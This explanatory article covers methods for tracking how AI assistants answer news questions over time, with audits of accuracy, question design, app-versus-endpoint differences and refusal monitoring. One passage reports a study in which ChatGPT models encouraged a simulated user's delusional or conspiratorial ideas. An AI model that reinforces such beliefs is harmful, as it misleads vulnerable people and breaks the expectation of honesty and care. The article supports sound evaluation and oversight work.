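# Tracking How AI Assistants Answer Questions About Fast-Moving News Over Time

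## What is being tracked, and why one test is not enough

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, that answers questions in ordinary language. Many people now ask assistants about the news. Tracking an assistant means repeatedly asking it the same or comparable questions, keeping the dated answers and grading them, so that people can see when the answers change and look for the cause. A tracker is a system or programme that does this on a regular schedule.

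Several things can change at once, which makes it hard to explain why an assistant's answer changed. In an invented example, a ferry sinks on 4 August 2026, and a tester with a paid ChatGPT account asks on three dates how many people died. The assistant answers nine on 5 August, eleven on 7 August and fourteen on 20 August. The correct answer rose from eleven to fourteen because three passengers died in hospital in the middle of the month. The change from nine to eleven is harder to explain, because the coastguard had announced eleven deaths on the evening of the accident, so "nine" was already out of date when ChatGPT gave it. Perhaps the search index, the stored collection of web pages from which the assistant draws, held only the earliest reports on 5 August and had caught up two days later. The model may also have changed. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a real update on 6 August to `chat-latest`,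 the name under which developers can use the latest model in ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans. A new model may choose better among the same pages. It is also possible that nothing changed and that the assistant would have given either number on either day. Three answers are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

A growing minority of people get news from AI chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the institute's annual survey, reports that 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called chatbots their main source. Among those who use them for news, 35% do so to get the latest news, where answers go out of date fastest. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9%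 in 2025, while 65% never do. Reuters Institute's *DNR executive summary*, however, lists the USA among the markets with no increase. The results may differ because Pew asked later in the year and did not ask about weekly use. Fewer Americans use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), published in October, puts the share at 8% of adults.

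### The parts of an assistant

An assistant's answers come from its model, a trained network that produces text one word or word piece at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software then draws one at random, with likelier pieces drawn more often, so two people who type the same question at the same moment can get different answers. Some models let developers reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but OpenAI does not allow this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Differences between answers from an unchanged assistant are ordinary variation. Drift is a lasting change in the answers to comparable questions, whatever its cause.

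A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* separates this date from an earlier one, up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ended in July 2025 and the most reliable knowledge in January 2025. Models also reach the public some months after their cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and a cutoff in January. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its successor, Fable 5.1. Someone who asked both models about an event in March 2026, with web search off, could get a guess from the older model and a correct account from the newer one, although the event had long been over.

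Developers reach a model through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it to other programs, and they request it by name. A pinned version is a name for one fixed release. OpenAI calls this a "snapshot" and says in *Chat Latest* that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer release. OpenAI introduced the alias `chat-latest` on 28 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it three times by 7 October. Google has similar "latest" names for its Gemini models, swaps the model behind them with every new release and promises developers two weeks' notice by email. A tracker that uses an alias stays close to what the public gets, but the model is replaced in the middle of its series. A pinned version keeps the model the same throughout, but after a few months the series may describe a model that few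 people still use.

How reliably a pinned name refers to an unchanged model depends on the company. Anthropic states that models with the same snapshot date are identical and do not change. Google says its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI offers no dated snapshot of its newest large model, only the single name given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, kept both names, and advised developers who send images to rerun their tests. The fix posed little risk to a tracker that uses only written questions, but one that uses news photographs for assistants to identify would have recorded a jump partway through its results, with no change in the model's name.

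Users of the consumer app do not fully control which model answers them. When OpenAI began to bring GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, only eligible paid plans received it, so free and paying users had different models on the same day. Heavy use can also change the model. In March, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A tester who sends two hundred questions in an afternoon may therefore be grading two models without knowing it.

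An assistant has several parts besides the model, and these often change with less notice. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Changing it changes the answers, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that companies disclose such changes inconsistently.

Retrieval is the step in which the assistant searches for documents and passes them to the model before it answers. Answers about recent news depend mostly on this step, because the events fall after the model's cutoff. The default ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered developers in July 2026 had a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so nearly a year of news could reach it only through search or through the user. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, Stanford HAI, 2026) describes an audit in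 which over 70% of the wrong answers were retrieval failures, where the assistant found no adequate source or answered from a related but different one. The search index also changes, without announcement, whenever the search system registers that a publisher has posted, corrected or removed a page.

Filters check both questions and answers, and may block either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, has safety classifiers that can decline a request. The endpoint returns such a refusal as a successful response, so a program that checks only for error messages will miss it. A company can also withhold AI answers from a whole class of questions. The Reuters Institute observed that Google turns off AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows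 original reporting instead. If Google changed which queries it excludes, a tracker would record many new or missing answers even though the model had not changed.

Finally, memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in 2024, and most of its large competitors followed. It may hold the user's name, job, location, preferred style of answer and earlier chats. Memory changes as the account is used, so after three months of daily questions about the same war, the account no longer has the same memory it started with.

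Many companies publish notes on changes to their models, and some do the same for their system prompts. These records may have gaps, since a company can train a model further without saying so.

### Audits and longitudinal tracking

Outsiders usually examine such a product through an audit, in which they send it controlled questions by program and analyse the answers, normally within one short period. On each of 14 days in February 2026, for example, Suzgun and Zou wrote 150 questions from that day's BBC reporting and put them to six chatbots. The best of these, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. The audit was careful, but it soon became dated. Google has since shut down the preview release of Gemini 3 Pro, which was also tested, and Anthropic's *Models overview* now recommends a line-up in which Sonnet 5.5 has replaced the Sonnet 4.5 used in the audit.

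Longitudinal tracking repeats the questioning every day or week over months or years and keeps the rounds comparable. It overlaps with auditing, because auditors sometimes repeat their audits and each round of tracking is a small audit. But two audits a year apart can show only that the answers differ, not when they changed, whether the change was sudden, or whether another change appeared and was reversed in between.

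Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, both at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for the longer record in an August 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They write about political information, but most of their reasoning applies to news in general. They use the acronym DEEP for four reasons that large language models, the kind of model inside assistants, are hard to study: they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

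They use *dynamic* to mean that answers vary because of random sampling, changes in the web pages and databases that a model consults, and changes to the model or system prompt, some of them unannounced. Concern about changes to the model or system prompt goes back at least to 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, documented drift in ChatGPT. *Ephemeral* refers to the answers. A Google AI Overview disappears when the user closes the page, and so does a ChatGPT conversation without a login. Subscribers may have a longer history, but the company holds it. Models are *embedded* in larger systems, so two services advertising the same model can behave differently because their filters differ, and an assistant that runs on a phone may use a smaller model than one in a data centre. *Personalised* covers memory and the other ways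 an answer can depend on who asks.

Of these four reasons, random sampling is a reason to ask many times on one day, but not to keep asking for a year. Embedding and personalisation are as much a problem for a tracker as for an audit. A programme that questions one endpoint from one clean account for five years will document that endpoint very well, but its results may still be wrong about what a subscriber with a long history sees on a phone. The strong argument for a continuing record rests mostly on the combination of lasting change and ephemeral answers. Metaxa and Engler give the example of a person who asks ChatGPT about eligibility to vote in a state primary and might have seen a different answer a week or a month before. If scholars later want to know whether such answers affected turnout, they will need answers recorded in the weeks before the vote, because unrecorded answers cannot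 be recovered.

Pinned versions help a little with this. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, so a researcher can still put a question from last summer to last summer's model. But with search on, the model will receive today's pages, and the app's system prompt and filters may also have changed, so the answer may not match the one it would have given then. Researchers running a tracker therefore have to choose their questions before anyone knows which will matter.

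Metaxa and Engler have a stake in this work. They run a tracker, AI Watchman, which questions models weekly on hundreds of topics. They are asking foundations and universities to fund shared infrastructure, and a future US administration to fund a programme at the National Science Foundation. They would also like AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access. The work is expensive. Their preliminary research suggests asking each question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result. At twenty repetitions, a modest weekly programme of 100 questions to five assistants in one language produces 10,000 answers a week, or 520,000 a year. Their interest is a reason to read their early findings with care, and they concede that sudden shifts in their data do not prove a cause. It has less bearing on the point about lost answers, which anyone can test by trying to find out what an assistant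 told other people last week.

### The steps of the work

A tracker's work runs roughly in the following order, although several of the steps go on side by side once it is under way.

1. Choose the questions: some that stay the same in every round, and some that follow the news.
2. Put them to the assistants on a schedule, and store each answer whole, with the time, the name of the model and the sources it cites.
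3. Grade each answer against what reliable sources had established when the assistant gave it.
4. Repeat identical questions within a short period to measure ordinary variation.
5. Watch for unannounced changes in the model, using questions whose correct answers do not move with the news.
6. When a provider releases a new version, put the same questions to the old and the new one.
7. Work out how much of a change comes from the model, how much from the search results and how much from events.
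8. In the first hours of an event, ask more often, and allow for the fact that there may be no settled answer yet.
9. Draw the trend line, mark on it every known change in the assistants and in the method, and compare it with those of other trackers.

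## Choosing the questions

The questions determine what a tracker can detect. Repeating a fixed panel of questions unchanged in every round makes the answers easier to compare over time. Fresh questions, which are drawn from current reporting and used only briefly, are closer to what people ask about the news. Most trackers need both, along with control questions whose right answers do not change with the news, to help reveal changes in the model.

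### Fixed panels and fresh questions

If an assistant answers 82 of 100 questions correctly in March and 74 of the same 100 in June, the drop cannot be due to harder questions. Ruling out that explanation is the main advantage of a fixed panel of questions, but the advantage weakens as the panel ages.

One reason is that the stored answers go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five well-known sets of factual questions against the facts as of July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, 24% to 64% of the stored answers were out of date, depending on the set. One set still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" lost a mark. GPT-4o mini lost marks this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These figures are approximate, because the program that looked up the current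 facts was right in only about 90% of the cases the researchers checked. A tracker can avoid most of the problem by updating its answer key.

Updating the answer key does not help once newer models have learned the answers in training, because the question then tests memory instead of search. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested several models without internet access on two sets of questions. One was FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions, some with answers that change over time, and the other was 200 new questions about events in November and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of FreshQA and 20.5% of the new questions. Part of the gap is probably due to difficulty, since each new question requires information from several articles. But the model also correctly answered 46.8% of the fastest-changing FreshQA questions without looking anything up.

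A published panel can also turn up in an assistant's search results. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical questions, which many websites copy. Gemini Deep Research, a product that carries out long web searches, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. The researchers found that such leaks could raise scores by up to 4%. Few websites are likely to copy a news tracker's questions, so the risk is smaller, but a four-point rise between rounds would be enough to look like a real improvement. The simplest precaution is to keep the questions and answer key private while they are in use.

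Fresh questions avoid much of this and need not be expensive. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to draft questions from recent articles, plan a new set every quarter, and put the cost of each release at about $700. But one day's questions may be harder than another's.

Changing the questions each day can move a tracker's score even when the assistant stays the same. In the BBC audit of February 2026, reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each assistant 150 new questions a day. GPT-5's daily score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, about what you would expect from an assistant with a constant 85% chance of getting each question right, so there is little sign that some days' news was much harder overall. The swings are larger with fewer questions. On the 25 daily questions from the BBC's US and Canada service,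 GPT-5's standard deviation was 6.6 points, so a tracker of that size would often record a fall of seven points or more with no change in the assistant. The problem may be worse over several months, because an election campaign and a quiet August produce different kinds of questions.

### Overlapping questions

School examiners have long had the same difficulty. Kolen (1988) asks whether one student has really achieved more than another if the first took an easier version of the test. Examiners adjust the scores for difficulty, which they call equating. When different groups take different versions, examiners include some of the same questions in each version. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists this among the standard designs and calls the shared part an anchor test. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that the anchor makes it possible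 to separate differences in the groups' ability from differences in the versions' difficulty.

A tracker can treat the same assistant in May and June as two groups of students taking tests that share some questions. For example, it might ask 200 questions each month, with 80 of them used in both months.

| Correct answers | Shared questions (80) | Fresh questions (120) | All questions (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
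| May | 64 (80%) | 108 (90%) | 172 (86%) |
| June | 68 (85%) | 90 (75%) | 158 (79%) |

The total fell by seven points, although the assistant did five points better on the shared questions. If June's fresh questions had been as easy as May's, and the assistant had improved by five points on those too, it would have answered 95% of them correctly, or 114. Adding the 68 shared questions it answered correctly gives 182 out of 200, or 91%. The total probably fell because June's fresh questions were about 20 points harder, not because the assistant got worse.

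Adding percentage points works badly near the top of the scale, because no score can pass 100%. Examiners therefore often use the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

On this scale, a score of *p* corresponds to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The rise from 80% to 85% on the shared questions is a gain of 0.35. A score of 90% corresponds to 2.20, and adding 0.35 gives 2.55, or about 93%. The assistant would then have answered about 111 of the fresh questions correctly, and its adjusted total would be 90%. This simplified calculation treats all the questions in a column as equally difficult, whereas a full analysis estimates the difficulty of each one.

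The adjustment depends entirely on the 80 shared questions, and the assistant gained only four correct answers on them, which ordinary variation could produce. It is reasonable to conclude that the total is no evidence of a decline, but establishing an improvement would require repeated answers or more shared questions. The fresh questions don't affect this comparison between months, but they cover current news, allow a fair comparison of several assistants on the same day, and supply some of the shared questions for July. In this way, a tracker can link many rounds without keeping any question for years. However, each link adds some error, so it is sensible to keep a few questions for much longer to check the whole chain.

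Questions about news can also get easier over time, which is mostly not a problem for school tests. By June, the events behind May's questions are a month old, and there may be more articles about them, with fewer mistakes. An assistant may therefore do better on the shared questions without having changed. If every assistant improves on them at once, better coverage is a likely explanation.

Another way to link two sets of questions is to give both to the same models, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does. A tracker could do this with a few pinned model versions. Their search results would still change, though, so it is best to make both adjustments and see whether they agree.

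*LiveBench* (2024) is a general test of language models whose developers replace about a sixth of the questions in each monthly update, so the whole set changes in roughly six months. They hold back new questions for a month before publishing them. In practice the updates are uneven. The second replaced 132 of 1,000 questions, all in mathematics. A news tracker that replaced questions this way would need shared questions in every topic, because shared sports questions would be little help in judging whether the political questions became harder.

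### The BBC test of February 2026

Suzgun and colleagues used only fresh questions. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top fifteen articles each day from six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translations of one English original. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all, each in the language of its article. Every question included the date, asked for a specific detail such as a figure, place or name, and gave five possible answers. The wrong options imitated common mistakes, such as a nearly correct number or a statement from the wrong person.

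Six assistants received the questions at the same time, with their own web search switched on, and gave 12,600 answers. A program marked each answer by reading the chosen letter. If it could not find a letter, it asked again up to three times, and counted the answer as wrong if there was still none. 88.1% of the answers were correct.

The researchers also ran three smaller tests. On 6 April they compared multiple choice with open answers, where the assistant has to produce the answer itself. They repeated the February questions from the US and Canada service with search turned off. They also wrote questions with false premises for four of the assistants. The table combines results from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues' paper, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, with figures from their project page. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the ranges for open answers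 span the scores given by three AI graders.

| Assistant | February, all languages | February, Hindi | 6 April, multiple choice | 6 April, open answers | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | 93 | 78–79 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 93 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 97 | 82–86 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 82.0 | 93 | 75–77 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 81 | 65–66 | 19 |
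| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | 69 | 45–47 | not tested |

Four of the six assistants scored above 90% on multiple choice, but none did on open answers. Removing the options lowered scores by 11 to 17 points for the five stronger assistants and by 22 for GPT-4o mini. An assistant that has found only part of the story can often rule out some of the options. A person who types a question into ChatGPT doesn't supply options, so the open scores are closer to ordinary use. However, they come from a single day, and Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from only 100 questions in four languages.

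According to the paper, the assistants ranked in the same order in both formats. The figures on the project page show one exception, Claude, which was second on multiple choice that day and fourth on open answers. It had led Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by only one question, so this hardly affects the overall ranking, but it is a reason not to read much into close rankings.

Language made a similar difference. The average score in Hindi was 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages, and every assistant did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages, according to the Stanford HAI summary. The assistants wrote fluent Hindi, but they often answered from English pages that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but GPT-5 found an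 English-language industry site and answered 10%.

Some of the gap has other causes. The Hindi service carried more local, transport and education news, on which the assistants did worse in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, and most involved retrieval. The assistant had found no adequate source in 38.8% of the errors, and in 32.7% it had used a source on the same topic with different details. It had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3%. All three judges agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

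The questions also caused some of the errors that the judges attributed to sources. One question was how much US tariff revenues had reached "last year" according to "the reported figures", but it did not specify whose figures. The BBC's figure was $240 billion, but Gemini 3 Pro found sources with several other figures and chose $320 billion.

Switching search off lowered scores on the US and Canada questions by 31 points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, with the other assistants in between. The assistants still answered 51% to 61% correctly, when guessing at random would give 20%. Many of the questions concerned new developments in long-running stories, where a model can make a good guess from its training data. In the *LiveNewsBench* test, which used open answers, models without search scored 3.5% to 21.5%. The two tests used different questions and mostly different models, but the size of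 the gap suggests that educated guesses raise multiple-choice scores a lot. Anyone building a tracker to measure search should test each draft question with search off and discard those that a model can answer anyway.

False premises had the largest effect. Over four days, the researchers altered one detail in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option, such as "none of the above". One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., following his death at 84, but it was his father who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that he was alive. The four assistants scored between 19% and 70% on the altered questions, compared with 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

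Some of that drop comes from the scoring. In its reasoning, Claude pointed out or corrected 78% of the false premises, but it chose the right option only 46% of the time. A user reading the full answer would often have seen the correction. GPT-5 would still do poorly if its reasoning were scored, because it identified only 36% of the false premises. Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as suggestive because the set was small and covered only one way of putting a false premise in a question.

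People misremember names and mix up events, so false-premise questions belong in a tracker. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also uses prompts that assume a false claim. These questions are best reported as a separate series, because replacing a tenth of a tracker's ordinary questions with them would lower GPT-5's score from 88% to about 81% even if the assistant had not changed.

The study's main limits are that all its questions came from one publisher, the BBC, and that the BBC is unusual. Its pages are easy to find on the web, so questions from smaller outlets would probably produce lower scores. It also restricts AI companies from collecting those pages, which puts companies that comply at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never did.

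The other limit is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also scored highest. It led Grok 4 by 0.6 points, or about 13 questions out of 2,100, and the researchers warn against relying on differences that small. They took precautions, such as working from BBC articles and giving every assistant the same questions. These reduce the risk that a model does better on questions it wrote, but cannot eliminate it. This possible advantage matters little for the Hindi gap, which appeared in every assistant.

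### Rules for the question set

A good question has one short, checkable answer and makes sense to someone who has not read the article. It should give the date and place and, where reports differ, name the source or define the quantity. "How many people did the coastguard say had died by 6 p.m. on 4 August?" is better than "How many people died?" Zhang and colleagues also exclude questions whose answers may change. A news tracker cannot exclude them, because changing answers are part of what it tracks, but it can state the time each answer applies to.

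The answer key has to keep the source's qualifiers. In the BBC test, one article put a television show's budget at "less than C$5m" an episode, but the answer key gave C$5m. Someone should also read the questions before they are sent to the assistants. In *LiveNewsBench*, a human checker rejected about 15% of the machine-written questions that had passed every automatic check. Leaving the bad questions in changed the six models' scores by about five points at most and did not change their ranking, so checking matters most for small sets and for any question whose answer a tracker plans to discuss individually. Where possible, a person or a model outside the test should write the questions.

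The wording of a shared question should stay exactly the same from round to round. If a change is unavoidable, the tracker should treat the result as a new question, or at least ask both versions for one round. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which measures how much rewording changes scores, has a useful check for whether two versions are equivalent, which is to ask whether someone who saw only the new one would arrive at the same answer.

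When a tracker covers several languages, its questions are better written from local reporting than translated from an English set, since translation would have hidden much of the Hindi problem. Each language needs its own score and its own shared questions. A question may also be unusually hard in one language, whatever its general difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for this by comparing languages through the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between them. To compare Hindi with English, and not just follow each over time, a tracker could include a small translated set. It should also send the questions from the country concerned if possible.

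Each topic needs a fixed share of the questions in every round, for example 30 on politics, 20 on business and 20 on local news. Otherwise a week full of local stories will look like a decline in accuracy. The shares should also reflect the tracker's purpose. Many of the BBC questions asked for details that few readers would look up, such as the time at which a town councillor learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. Such questions show well whether an assistant found a particular report, but their score does not estimate how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. A tracker meant to estimate that needs questions closer to the ones people ask, drawn from several publishers.

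The tracker should decide in advance when to retire a question. Good reasons to retire one are that it no longer makes sense, that it has appeared online with its answer, or that models can answer it without search. A question also stops being useful once every assistant gets it right round after round. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem with anchor questions in general, which measure a model poorly if it is much stronger or weaker than the models used to set the scale. Retiring easy questions lowers the raw score, so the tracker should retire them gradually and keep enough shared questions to adjust for the change. A poor result for one assistant is never a reason to drop a question. Retired questions should stay on file with their keys and dates so that other researchers can tell exactly which questions produced a given score. For the same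 reason, each round's set should have a version number, as in *OKBench* (2025), which builds daily question sets from the news.

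## Collecting and storing the answers

A tracker can collect answers from the consumer app, which most people use, or from the developer endpoint, which is easier to automate. The two can give different answers under the same model name, so the tracker should record which one each answer came from.

### The app and the endpoint

Testers who use the app see what a user would see, but they control little of what the provider adds to the model. Through the API endpoint, they can choose the model, write the system prompt, turn search on or off, and send thousands of questions with a script, but the answers won't reflect anything the provider adds only in the app.

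For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, through both the app and the closest matching endpoint. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery. The endpoints scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but results on single tests ranged from below the app to 28 points above it. The choice of app or endpoint could also reverse a ranking. On the social bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the endpoint (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

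The researchers then tried to make the endpoints behave like the apps. Adding system prompts that have circulated publicly reduced the average absolute difference only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. Some of the gap may exist because the apps and endpoints run different models, since providers do not generally reveal which exact version runs in the app. The study also provides little direct evidence about news, because the researchers switched web search off wherever they could.

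In part of *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) left search on and put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4, three times in ChatGPT and three times through the endpoint. They measured the overlap in cited web pages by dividing the number of pages two answers share by the number of different pages the two cite in total. Two answers that cite five pages each and share one would score one ninth, or 11%. Repeated answers from the same route scored 17% to 18%, and answers from different routes scored 10.9%. The diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts in the answers differed much less, scoring 59% across the two routes and 62% within one on the same measure. The choice of route may therefore matter more for tracking which outlets assistants cite than for grading a single fact.

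A tracker cannot correct for the difference between the app and the endpoint with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the difference can change from one model to another. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. With GPT-4o, the endpoint produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the delusion, as the app. With GPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the endpoint. OpenAI's documentation described both endpoints as a way to test the models used in ChatGPT.

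A sensible compromise is to collect the main series through the endpoint and ask the app a smaller sample of the same questions at the same time. If the tracker is meant to report what the public sees, the main series should come from the app.

The terms of service make that harder. Providers build endpoints for programs to use, though they limit how fast a customer can send questions. Wang and colleagues warn that the apps' terms may restrict automated browsing, even for research. They sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that pace, asking 100 questions twenty times each would take about 40 hours per assistant. People can also enter the questions by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues' research assistants did, but this is practical only for small samples. Terms differ between companies and change over time, so whoever runs a tracker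 should check them before starting and keep a dated copy.

### The dispute over voting answers

A test of voting information in autumn 2026 led to a dispute about this choice. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven products throughout the midterm campaign: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey Digital copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

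In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The group judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

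According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that part of a nonprofit's test had used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions measures that direct people to accurate voting information, and some of these could exist only in the app. A simpler possibility is that web search was off at the endpoint, where developers have to switch it on. Without search, Claude would answer from its training data, which may contain old deadlines. However, the objection requires the endpoint to do much worse than the app, and Wang and colleagues found that endpoints usually do slightly better. Their tests did not cover voting rules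 or use search, so they don't show whether the objection is right.

Asking the same questions through the endpoint and the app on the same day, with search on in both, and publishing the two error rates would settle the question. If Claude's rate were 33% at the endpoint and 10% in the app, two hundred questions put to each would show the difference clearly. The nonprofit's October announcement gives only one rate for Claude, so readers cannot check the nonprofit's reply to the objection. The objection does not affect the result for Copilot.

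In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers as inaccurate. The organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web versions. Voters who use Claude directly are likely to do so in the app, so the app's error rate matters most to them. Anthropic reports that 0.51% of US conversations in the app in a recent week were about elections or voting.

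### Accounts, location, language and memory

A tracker should keep all four of these the same from round to round, or a new account or server may look like drift.

Wang and colleagues used several new accounts with each provider, all on the same subscription plan and network. They rotated the accounts, started each round of questions in a fresh browser profile, and put every question in a new chat. Using several accounts makes it easier to notice when one of them gets unusual answers.

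An app may also handle some questions differently. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health mode for all 50 of their test questions, but it started for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. A news tracker should therefore record any label, banner or special mode that appears with an answer.

Location matters most when the correct answer depends on it. US voting rules differ by state and often by county, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. Anyone tracking how an assistant answers "where do I vote?" has to ask from a known location and record it.

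Language can affect whether a user gets an answer. From September, the midterm test included Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For the voting questions, 32% of the Spanish attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. A tracker that graded only the answers it received would miss much of this difference. ISD also compared Spanish with English in its test of six models, published in September.

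Less is known about how assistants' memory of their users affects answers. The Tow Center warned in Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026 that this memory could keep people from accurate information. Three MIT researchers are studying how answers about elections vary by user, but Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that they consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

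A tracker should switch memory off for its main series. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat does this for a single conversation. Where no such option exists, the tracker can delete each conversation right after saving it, as Pu and colleagues did in the health mode, though this is less reliable. To study personalisation, the tracker can add separate accounts with prepared histories, such as one that has often discussed a particular party. It should put the same questions to at least two clean accounts at the same time. If the clean accounts' answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the prepared account's, there is no sign that memory made a difference.

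### How AI Watchman collects its data

AI Watchman, which Metaxa helped build, tracks when models refuse to produce text on social and political subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AI Watchman does not grade accuracy, but its designers had to solve many of the problems that a news tracker faces.

They began with 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected about ten Wikipedia pages for each topic and had 3,121 after removing irrelevant pages and duplicates. They fixed each page to one saved version, identified by its revision number, so if a model repeats a page in July and refuses to in September, an edit to the page can't be the reason. They also had the pages translated into Chinese.

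In each round, the system sends every page to the models and asks them to repeat it. This needs no answer key, because a model either repeats the text or does not. But the request is unusual, and a model that refuses to repeat a long article about abortion might still answer a question about it. In 2025 a round took about ten days, so the system sent the pages every two weeks. Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly in their August 2026 article.

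The system detects refusals by their wording and by error codes. For each model, the researchers compiled a list of phrases such as "I can't repeat" by reading the first round of answers. These lists go out of date, and the researchers had to write an almost entirely new one for GPT-5. The system checks error codes because GPT-5 returned some refusals as errors that OpenAI had not documented, and DeepSeek returned many of its refusals as errors. A program that treated these errors as technical faults would not have recorded the refusals.

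Some refusals had more to do with the length of the page than its subject. In its first round, GPT-4.1 cited length as a reason in 103 of its 166 refusals. From 15 August 2025, the system shortened such pages to their first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. If the model still refused, the system counted a refusal.

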